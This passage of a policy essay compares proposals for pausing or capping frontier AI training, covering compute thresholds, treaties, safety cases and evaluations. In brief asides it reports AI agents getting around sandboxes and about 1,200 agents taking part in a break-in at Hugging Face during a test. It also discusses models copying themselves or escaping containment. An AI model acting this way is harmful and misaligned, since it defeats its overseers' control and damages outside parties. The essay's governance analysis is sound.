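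PauseAI applies the strict rule only to general AI, and says that almost all existing AI and most future models would be legal. But it defines a general model as one that exceeds any of the three thresholds, and two of those measure size rather than breadth. A very large model trained only on biology and chemistry could therefore count as general. Narrow systems are also not fully exempt, because PauseAI does not limit the billion-parameter approval rule to general models. A hospital's large diagnostic model could escape the prohibition and still need a permit.

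### How the rules would apply to a model released in 2026

Consider a general-purpose model that a leading company trained with 10^26 FLOP, a realistic figure, and released in 2026.

| Clause | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| Approval for training above about 1 billion parameters | Yes |
| More than 10^12 parameters | Possibly; companies often keep this number secret |
| More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Yes, by a factor of ten |
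| Expected MMLU score above 86% | Almost certainly, since GPT-4 reached that level in 2023 |
| No dangerous capabilities before deployment | Probably, depending on the agency's list |
| Veto by a coalition of countries | Only if the system counted as superhuman |

Exceeding any one threshold triggers the pause, so the amount of compute alone would be enough. The company could not have started training without a guarantee of safety. The same rule would presumably have stopped the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

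Many much weaker models would also pass the threshold, because a score of 86% on MMLU is no longer unusual. PauseAI says in its FAQ that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably will not be either. It wants to stop anyway because it expects that one of the future models will eventually be fatal and nobody knows which. That is a reasonable argument for a safety margin, but the margin grows as harmless models pass the threshold, and PauseAI will find it harder to convince people that the threshold belongs there.

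PauseAI does not ask companies to withdraw existing models, and it does not say whether training one further would count as a new training run. This could become a large loophole, because companies often improve models this way.

### What a guarantee of safety could mean

PauseAI has described its safety condition in several ways. In the proposal, safety must be "guaranteed", while in the FAQ people must know how to build "provably safe" AI. Barten and Meindertsma wrote that regulators must be convinced that a particular model will not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI. They also wanted researchers to have "decisively solved" alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes,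 PauseAI's chief executive, say more loosely that people should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" they know how to keep them safe and under control.

A guarantee could mean a formal proof, a safety case or agreement among experts. The wording matters because evidence well short of a proof might convince a regulator.

The strictest standard would be a formal proof, in which engineers specify exactly what a program must never do, then prove mathematically that no input can make it do so. They have done this for some small, carefully designed programs, but nobody can do it for a frontier model in 2026. The model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no one designed individually, and there is no precise mathematical statement of "does not harm people" to prove. If PauseAI means "provably safe" literally, nobody is close to meeting the condition.

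A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already rely on safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks developers for a "high-confidence" safety case before they deploy models above set thresholds, and calls for monitoring afterwards.

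Companies can write a safety case today, but there is good reason to doubt that one for the strongest models would deserve high confidence. In spring 2026, agents got around OpenAI's sandboxes, so any argument that relied on those sandboxes would have been wrong. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that existing safeguards cannot keep up with the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Timing is another difficulty, because PauseAI wants the guarantee before training, when developers can only reason from smaller models and from their plans for containing the new one. IDAIS wants the safety case later, before deployment, when testers can examine a finished model.

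Expert agreement would be the easiest to measure, but it does not exist either. PauseAI reports that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as human extinction, between 2% and 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the average is around 14% and the median is 5%. PauseAI notes that self-selection may make safety researchers more worried than most people and AI developers less worried. These estimates are about AI as a whole rather than any one model, but they show that researchers are far from agreeing that superintelligence would be safe.

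A pause might help experts to agree. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, observes in *Pause World* that most people who understand the newest models work for the industry or depend on it. Independent academics usually publish on models at least a year old. Elmore thinks these academics could catch up if companies stopped releasing new models. That is plausible for questions about existing models, but studying them may not show how a much more capable model will behave. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post about one of the group's demonstrations, raises this doubt by asking how useful extra time with current AI would be for alignment research, and how anyone would know when it was safe to proceed.

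Even a perfect proof of safety would not meet the second condition, democratic control. Barten and Meindertsma wrote that people disagree about which values a superintelligence should follow, and that it is unclear whether any organisation or political system could control it. They wanted these problems addressed as well before development passed the danger line.

### When the pause becomes a ban

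If nobody can ever guarantee that a powerful general model is safe, the pause becomes a permanent ban, as PauseAI openly accepts. The pause would also become permanent if alignment were solvable but no regulator could tell that someone had solved it. Elmore leaves this possibility open too, asking whether AI may have to stay below a certain line forever and what principle would determine that line.

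Critics can therefore say that PauseAI wants a ban and calls it a pause. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that a halt could become permanent in practice even if the safety problem had a solution. It compares this to nuclear power in the United States, where new plants are legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules. People who oppose AI for other moral or economic reasons might also try to prolong a temporary halt.

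PauseAI's FAQ denies wanting to ban all AI, but says the group wants "a ban on more powerful general AI systems" until they are provably safe and under democratic control. Da Rui and Fournes add that the pause is "an instrument, not our end goal", and that PauseAI would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. So PauseAI accepts the word "ban" for the near future, and its critics are right that the ban might never end. The two sides disagree about whether that would be a bad result.

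PauseAI compares AI to a new aeroplane that nobody would board if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. The comparison works for anyone who believes that number, but the median answer was 5%. Going without more capable AI might also mean losing medical and scientific advances, whereas a passenger who stays at home loses only a trip. Elmore thinks narrow systems could supply many of those benefits, so less would be lost by waiting.

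The nuclear comparison is harder to answer, because PauseAI does not say how much risk would be acceptable. Aircraft and reactor regulators accept a small chance of disaster. An agency that had to guarantee safety could always ask for one more study, and its officials would have reason to, since they would be blamed for an accident but not for a delay. PauseAI could reduce this problem by stating a maximum risk. It may not have worked out such details partly because it does not usually write policy. Da Rui and Fournes leave that to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI, and argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand".

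### Limits on publication and on hardware

A halt lasting decades also becomes harder to enforce. When PauseAI wrote its proposal, training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost millions of dollars and needed many chips, which inspectors could track. But better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost. PauseAI expects that people will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests two long-term policies for governments to consider.

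The first is to limit the publication of more efficient training algorithms. One example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all recent progress in language models. PauseAI worries that another such discovery could cause a sudden jump in capability, or let people spread a training run over many scattered computers that are hard to find. The limits would also cover runtime improvements, which make an existing model more capable without retraining it.

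The second is to limit progress in hardware, including chip design, photonic chips, quantum computers and lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Barten and Meindertsma's narrower idea was to make sure new consumer hardware cannot do large-scale training and to monitor all hardware that can. In December 2025, PauseAI planned a protest in Amsterdam to urge the Dutch government and ASML, which makes lithography machines, to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence.

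These policies would affect far more people than the halt on training. Weather forecasting, medicine and games also benefit from faster chips, and many people would consider limits on what scientists may publish a violation of free speech and free research. In the 2025 version, PauseAI suggested enforcing these limits in the same way as bans on illegal pornography. That comparison is weak, because a moderator can recognise an illegal image, while the danger of an algorithm may take years to become clear. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, presented it as a better method for machine translation. Stopping it would have required blocking a great deal of ordinary computer science.

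By April 2026 PauseAI was using a better comparison, with biosecurity, where it says that others have limited the publication of dangerous research "quite effectively". The record is mixed. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but it later changed its mind, and journals published both papers in 2012. *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research, calls such restrictions controversial but says AI policy can learn from them. AI researchers have no list comparable to the viruses and toxins that worry biologists, and the same efficient algorithm could train a dangerous general model or one of the narrow medical systems that PauseAI wants to keep.

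A ban on publication could also make the pause harder to lift. Companies already keep many of their best methods private, so the ban would mostly affect universities and open projects. Elmore hopes the independent scientists who work there will reach a consensus on whether AI is safe, but they would be unable to share some of what they learn about how it works.

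## Caps on training compute

Most plans for a halt, including PauseAI's, use training compute to decide which runs must stop. The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and any fixed limit becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

### Why campaigners count operations

A limit on what models can do would be more direct. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI and would have preferred such a limit. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. They therefore use compute as a substitute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives four reasons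 for doing so:

- Training compute roughly tracks what a model can do.
- Developers can estimate it before a run begins, so they are unlikely to cross a limit by accident.
- Outsiders can check it by monitoring AI chips, because a frontier model needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialised.
- It tracks the cost of a run, so a limit can spare hobbyists.

The first reason depends on scaling laws. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that a model's errors in predicting the next word fall along a smooth curve as compute rises, but the curve does not show when a model will acquire a particular skill. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, the head of ControlAI, called compute "a very good proxy" and the best one available. He added that even people who know the scaling laws cannot say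 when a model will write code or persuade people as well as a human does.

The link between training compute and capability is also fairly loose. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that performed nearly as well as the best models of its time, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used at least 25 times as much.

### Estimating the size of a run

A developer can estimate the compute of a planned run with a simple formula:

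C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model reads during training. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. Training one with 10^12 parameters takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the run reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

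Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many smaller parts. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a single token. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. But if it has more than 10^12 parameters in total, it exceeds PauseAI's parameter limit however little it is trained. Compute is a better measure than total parameters of the work that went into such a model, although the inactive parameters also add to its ability.

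In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers get the most out of a fixed amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula implies that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a dense model with roughly 90 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. MIRI estimates that a run that size would cost around a million dollars.

### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

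The first detailed plan for a cap came out eight months after the pause letter. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, wrote out a full treaty while he was working at Conjecture. It has two thresholds:

- Above the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits, information security and forecasts of dangerous capabilities.
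- Above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, no civilian or military body may develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use a system.

The ban on possession and use makes the treaty much stricter than PauseAI's proposal, which leaves existing models alone. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them openly. Companies could switch off the models they run themselves, but Scher and colleagues think nobody can stop people from using models they have already downloaded. The Moratorium Threshold also applies to every kind of AI, so the treaty would ban large protein models as well as large chatbots.

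A separate clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they need, so it would cover a breakthrough that let someone build such a system below the cap. But Miotti defines human-level AI only as matching human performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" without being confined to a narrow field, and he provides no test. People would disagree strongly about whether the best models of 2026 already meet this definition. The clause therefore has the same weakness that Dean Ball found in the Statement on Superintelligence.

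Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time, and his summary of the treaty says the thresholds will have to come down. The articles require governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, but not to lower it. An international agency would have the power to adjust both thresholds, but governments would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency.

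The same agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. It would be judging its own readiness, even though the treaty is meant to address overconfidence among developers. The treaty also doesn't exempt the agency from the cap, so it would have to rely on theory and experiments with smaller models, and it is unclear how these could provide the evidence.

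The treaty would take effect sixty days after a second country ratified it, so two small states could bring it into force without binding any leading company. A country could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events, which might well include a rival's breakthrough in AI, had endangered its supreme interests.

Miotti's treaty also has a gap in its definition of FLOP. It counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of the work in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the total operations in the developer's chosen format or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

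### *A Narrow Path* and its twenty years

By 2024 Miotti was leading ControlAI, and its plan, *A Narrow Path*, relies less on a single number. In the first of the plan's three phases, Safety, countries immediately adopt laws strict enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, they set up international institutions so that these laws do not collapse under competition. The third, Flourishing, is about developing the science needed for powerful AI that stays under human control.

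In the first phase, developers would still need a licence for models above a certain compute threshold. The plan would also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and systems whose behaviour nobody can bound in advance. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti said governments should not rely on compute thresholds alone, because better algorithms and longer computation during use can improve a model without more training compute.

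He called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because anyone who proposes a measure has to ask whether it would hold for that long, which is a harder test than whether it would help a little. He also thought that governments need many years to build new institutions. By the plan's estimate, superintelligence could arrive in 3 to 15 years, so a ban that failed after ten might be useless.

Twenty years is closer to a minimum for the plan's ban than an end date, although some descriptions call the plan a 20-year moratorium. Miotti agreed with his interviewer that, in principle, nobody should build superintelligence until people can understand and control it. Even the plan's third phase is about powerful tools, not superintelligence.

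ControlAI posted the summary on an online forum, where readers raised two objections. One reader thought the main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop people from finding better algorithms. Another argued that the ban on AI systems improving other AI systems would be too unpopular if it was strict and useless if it was weak. ControlAI replied that the ban covered only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not programs that people write by hand. A reader then asked whether this definition included nearly all useful AI, such as ChatGPT. It seems to, since training is a form of mathematical optimisation. The ban would still apply only when such a system improves another one, but by 2026 the leading labs were using AI in this way, and Brakel wanted to limit it.

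### What each threshold triggers

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher cap. His essay Keep the Future Human suggests 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a system. The US government would first ask companies to stop larger runs if they are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. It would urge other countries to follow and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. An agency could later lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe.

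Governments also use compute thresholds, though for milder purposes. The first to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union and California have their own thresholds. The table compares the activists' numbers with those in law.

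| Proposal or law | Threshold | Type of rule | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | Regulation | Developers and users must show that they follow safeguards |
| | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | Nobody may develop, possess or use the system |
| PauseAI | 1 billion parameters, as an example | Approval | An international agency decides on each run |
| | 10^25 FLOP, among other limits | Prohibition | No training unless safety is guaranteed |
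| MIRI's draft, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | Reporting and approval | Inspectors approve and monitor the run |
| | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition | No further training of an existing model |
| | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | No new run |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition | No new run |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting and safety duties | The company notifies the European Commission, assesses and reduces risks, and reports serious incidents |
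| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Reporting | The company publishes safety information and reports critical incidents |

Neither of the two laws forbids a training run. The EU and PauseAI both set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a company that crosses it has extra duties under the EU's law, while under PauseAI's rule it could not train the model at all. A crude threshold does much less harm when it only triggers reporting, because including a harmless model mostly just adds paperwork. Pistillo and colleagues discuss using thresholds this way in law, to identify the models that deserve regulators' attention.

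The difference between supervising models above a compute threshold and prohibiting them will matter more as ordinary models grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators may struggle to supervise that many, but companies could still release them, whereas a prohibition at the same level would stop every new one.

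The activists' caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, excluding the 10^12 limit that Stop AI proposes as part of a permanent ban. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need. MIRI describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little, at least with the algorithms available when the agreement begins. It deliberately sets the cap low enough to rule out models that it does not consider dangerous. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where a sensible driver brakes at once. Aguirre's cap would allow training runs about ten times larger than one of 10^26 FLOP. The choice between the two caps depends on how soon a person expects superintelligence to arrive and how much they would lose by stopping early.

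### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A cap on compute does not stop people from finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. MIRI thinks it has recently fallen much faster. Nobody has settled the present rate, so the table also illustrates three higher rates.

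If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 12 ÷ log10(r) months and a hundredfold in twice that time. After a hundredfold fall, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would match a run of 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
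| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

At the slowest of these rates, governments could keep up by meeting yearly and cutting the cap by two-thirds each time. At the fastest, they would have to cut it by 98% each time, and a one-year delay could make the cap almost useless.

The cap would lose some of its force before it applied. MIRI imagines that its agreement might take effect one or two years after it was proposed. After two years at the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the proposal. At the sixteenfold rate, the equivalent would be about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, in the range of the largest runs of 2025.

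Lowering the cap also eventually becomes impractical. At the threefold rate, governments would have to reduce it from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years to keep it equally strict. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in around a week. Below that level, inspectors would have to monitor small firms and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

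Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which PauseAI worries about. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

Their answer is to restrict research on better algorithms as well. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so a secret discovery would be of little use in a monitored data centre. This would make the cap last longer, but the treaty would be much more intrusive. A compute cap without research limits, such as the one in Miotti's treaty, may only delay the systems it is meant to prevent.

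The fall might be slower under a cap for two reasons. First, researchers often need large runs to find out whether a new method works at scale, and a cap would prevent those runs. Second, estimates of efficiency usually measure how little compute developers need to match an existing model, which may be easier than reaching a new level of capability. Both reasons are plausible, but no one has tested them under a real halt.

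### Learning from trial and error

A threshold has the clearest meaning for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

The 6ND formula fits this stage poorly. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6 more. If the developer discards nine attempts in ten, about 70% of the compute goes into producing text that the model never learns from. Companies might disagree about whether to count that compute as training. MIRI acknowledges that researchers still have to define such details, and that they understand the link between compute and capability less well at this stage than in pre-training.

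A small amount of post-training might add a dangerous skill to a model that was already legal. MIRI's draft treats reinforcement learning as training and limits post-training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. A developer could add about 3% more compute to a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. Miotti's treaty refers to the compute "required to develop" a system, which probably includes post-training, but he does not say so.

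### Thinking longer and running more copies

Developers can also improve results by using more compute at inference, when they run a finished model. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. None of this changes the model's parameters, so a cap on training compute does not apply.

A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, so ten trillion tokens of reasoning would use roughly 10^24 FLOP, the most that Miotti's cap allows for training a model. A company can also run many copies at once, as OpenAI did with the roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the events leading to the Hugging Face break-in. A training cap limits how capable each agent is, but not how many agents a company runs or for how long.

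Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on running a system is meant to cover this. The limit is generous, equal to the top speed of about 100,000 H100s. A much lower cap would affect many ordinary services, because companies use the same chips to answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm just by being run, governments would have to control inference too. They consider such controls more invasive, which is one of their arguments for stopping before anyone trains such a model.

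### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's skill with far less compute than the teacher's training required. If regulators count only the compute used to train the student, the student may fall well below a threshold that the teacher exceeds.

Keep the Future Human counts the compute used to produce a model's training data toward the model's total. If another model generated that data, the compute used to create that model counts too. The count stops at material that a human has significantly changed. In principle, this prevents developers from evading a cap by using another model to generate training data. But a developer may not know which web pages in a training set came from an AI model, or how much a person edited them, so an inspector could have a hard time checking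 the total.

Distillation is a smaller threat to a cap than it first appears, because a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do. If a treaty prevented anyone from training stronger teachers, distillation alone could not improve students indefinitely. But companies could still distill from the dozens of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before any treaty existed, and they could combine distillation with reinforcement learning or more compute at inference.

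### Limits on capability, and on companies

Because of these gaps, critics want the rules to depend on what a model can do. A small model that helps someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous than a huge one that translates novels, but a compute threshold covers only the second. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure the danger directly, and they do not become outdated each time someone finds a better algorithm.

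*Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fixed thresholds will always become outdated because AI keeps changing. It gives the example of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying that a model below it might become risky through a better design or more compute at inference, and that revisions will take years. This criticism is partly unfair, because the Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it because of its capabilities. But the Commission can use those powers only if it notices the model in time.

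Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose instead that laws on frontier AI cover large developers as a whole rather than particular models or uses. That would solve several of the problems with counting compute, because a company could not escape its duties by distilling a model or moving compute from training to inference. The approach suits rules about security, testing and reporting, but it is less useful for a halt, because a government would still have to specify which of the company's activities are illegal.

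Supporters of compute caps reply that training compute is a crude measure, but one that people can check. Two governments may disagree for months about whether a model has a dangerous capability, and a developer can choose easy tests or fail to bring out everything the model can do. Governments have much less room to argue over how many chips a data centre has and how many hours they ran, as long as they know where the data centre is. *Beyond the Threshold* also acknowledges this advantage, despite its criticism.

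Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit avoids disputes about what counts as a large bomb. But the two sides disagreed about how accurately they could measure an explosion from a distance, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better verification. A cap on training compute could lead to a similar dispute and delay if governments agree on the cap before they agree on how to count compute.

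Governments could use a compute threshold to decide which training runs need permission, and capability tests to decide what happens to the finished models. They could then restrict some dangerous models trained below the threshold and allow some harmless ones trained above it. Anyone who shares MIRI's fear would still want a cap, because a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it.

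## A treaty that halts development when tests show danger

The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would use training compute to decide which models to test, and would halt development only if the tests show an unacceptable risk. A compute cap, by contrast, stops a training run because of its size, before anyone knows whether the model would be dangerous. Otto Barten, the group's director, proposed the treaty in TIME in November 2024. He had argued for a pause in 2023 alongside the founder of PauseAI, but now wrote that many people did not find a global pause politically palatable.

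### How the treaty would work

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the idea into a list of provisions. The treaty would need at least the United States and China, and would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It would work as follows:

1. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and revise it over time. The authors do not suggest a number.
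2. The institutes or other public bodies test every model above the threshold at intervals during its development. They get more access than ordinary users, which can include examining the model's parameters and retraining it.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and its safety culture.
4. The institutes decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use.
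5. If they decide that it does, governments make sure that its development pauses.

The two versions of the proposal differ on what would stop. In TIME, Barten wrote that countries would halt "any potentially unsafe training" within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. In the paper, only work on the model that failed would stop. Governments might find the narrower rule easier to accept, but a rival with a nearly identical model could continue until its own next test.

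The paper also contains two standards of proof. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause follows only if the institutes determine that the model does pose one. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain what happens when an institute cannot tell.

Neither version has a procedure for lifting the halt. The closest is Barten's proposal in TIME to let labs develop more general AI if they can show a regulator that the risk of losing control is below, "say", 0.002% per year. He describes this as the threshold people accept for nuclear reactors. The paper cites a laxer American goal for reactors, which works out to 0.01% per year and is close to the one Tegmark used.

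A limit of 0.002% is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each model separately. If a hundred models were each at the limit and their risks were independent, the total would be about 0.2% per year, or 2% over a decade. It would also be hard to show that a model meets the limit. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on how AI models escape control.

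### What earlier treaty proposals recommend

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements published since 2023. Most set a compute threshold but differ on what should happen above it. Some have a single threshold with one set of requirements, while others add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could develop models. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for such a laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Observatory's treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

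The reviewed authors also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he notes that tests are better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. A model that fails a biology exam probably cannot help anyone make a weapon, but passing does not show that it can. He suggests tests that leave little room for doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether a model enables non-experts to make a bioweapon. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries do. Ideally, developers would also show how a system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that they cannot yet do so.

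There is more agreement that the tests are immature. The British government's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Some reviewed authors also doubt that states will ratify any treaty soon, and would rather build on voluntary standards and existing bodies.

### Why governments might accept it

The main argument for a conditional treaty is political. Barten wrote that all AI at the time was far below the level at which people could lose control, so the treaty would not restrict existing products or future single-purpose systems, such as those for climate modelling. A government that expects dangerous AI to be decades away should therefore expect to give up little by promising to halt. Barten wants the treaty in place early because another breakthrough like the Transformer might let a company reach AGI after only a few months of training. The idea builds on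 a 2024 article in *Science*, in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended "if-then commitments", promises that take effect if a model is found to have specified dangerous capabilities.

Tests also produce evidence, which may persuade people who dismiss forecasts. Scholefield and colleagues think the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents.

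The treaty would still place a heavy burden on governments from the first day, because they would have to open their companies' most valuable models, and perhaps their military models, to inspectors. A commenter on *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the announcement of the paper, compares the problem to climate change, where large polluters have been reluctant to accept burdens they consider disproportionate. The commenter adds that the leading AI powers had recently become less willing to bind themselves. A government that readily signs a promise to halt development may also find it hard to keep later, because a model that fails the tests is likely to be among the most valuable in the world.

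### Whether the alarm would come in time

Under this treaty, the dangerous model may already exist when it fails a test. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how this kind of safeguard is supposed to work. Evaluators think of ways a future system could cause harm and identify weaker "precursor" capabilities that should appear first. They then design tasks that require those capabilities and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, development or deployment stops until there are sufficient precautions. The method works only if the precursor appears far enough ahead of the full capability for evaluators to notice it and prevent the full capability from emerging.

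Anthropic's experience suggests that nobody can measure this gap. An early version of its safety policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024 because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

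Even a reliable sixfold buffer would not last long. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, because developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, they would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months (12 × log 6 ÷ log 9), or five if AI doubled the pace of progress. Within that time, governments would have to confirm the test result, agree on what it meant and enforce the halt.

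The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and the test itself gave the agents a reason to attack, which shows a further difficulty. An institute with access to OpenAI's records might have raised the alarm in May, but inspectors who visited periodically would have had to notice what the company's own staff missed for two months.

PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* similarly argues that preventing the release of a dangerous model is not enough, because a model could copy itself to other machines or build more powerful AI while still inside the lab. PauseAI wants a "Pause Button" that halts development worldwide when evaluations show that dangerous capabilities are emerging, before they fully mature. Making test results the condition for starting a halt fits poorly with PauseAI's main proposal, which would begin the halt now and warns against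 relying on tests alone. PauseAI could reasonably support both if the tests were a backup until a pause is in place. It also hopes that governments will adopt the same benchmarks and red lines, as a step towards a treaty.

### Whether the institutes could decide

Barten would let the safety institutes decide the hardest question, which is how close to loss of control is too close. He argues that they know how to evaluate models and that, as public bodies, they are independent of the mostly private labs. But when Scholefield and colleagues wrote their paper, developers were often reporting to the institutes voluntarily. An institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access cannot order that company to stop. The treaty would have to create that authority through national law in every country that signed.

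An institute can also be independent of companies without being independent of its government. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would need to accept each other's results. American and Chinese officials would then each decide whether their own country's models were too dangerous to continue developing, knowing that failing a domestic model would help the other country. Barten listed China among the countries with an institute, but the later paper says it had no official national one, only five organisations that together did similar work.

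The treaty could reduce this conflict of interest by having a joint panel review each result. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections, but they leave the decision about risk to the institutes.

### What the tests can show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two assumptions that governments or companies often rely on when they use evaluations to argue that a system is safe. They assume that a model which does not show a capability in tests probably cannot use it to cause harm, and that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives.

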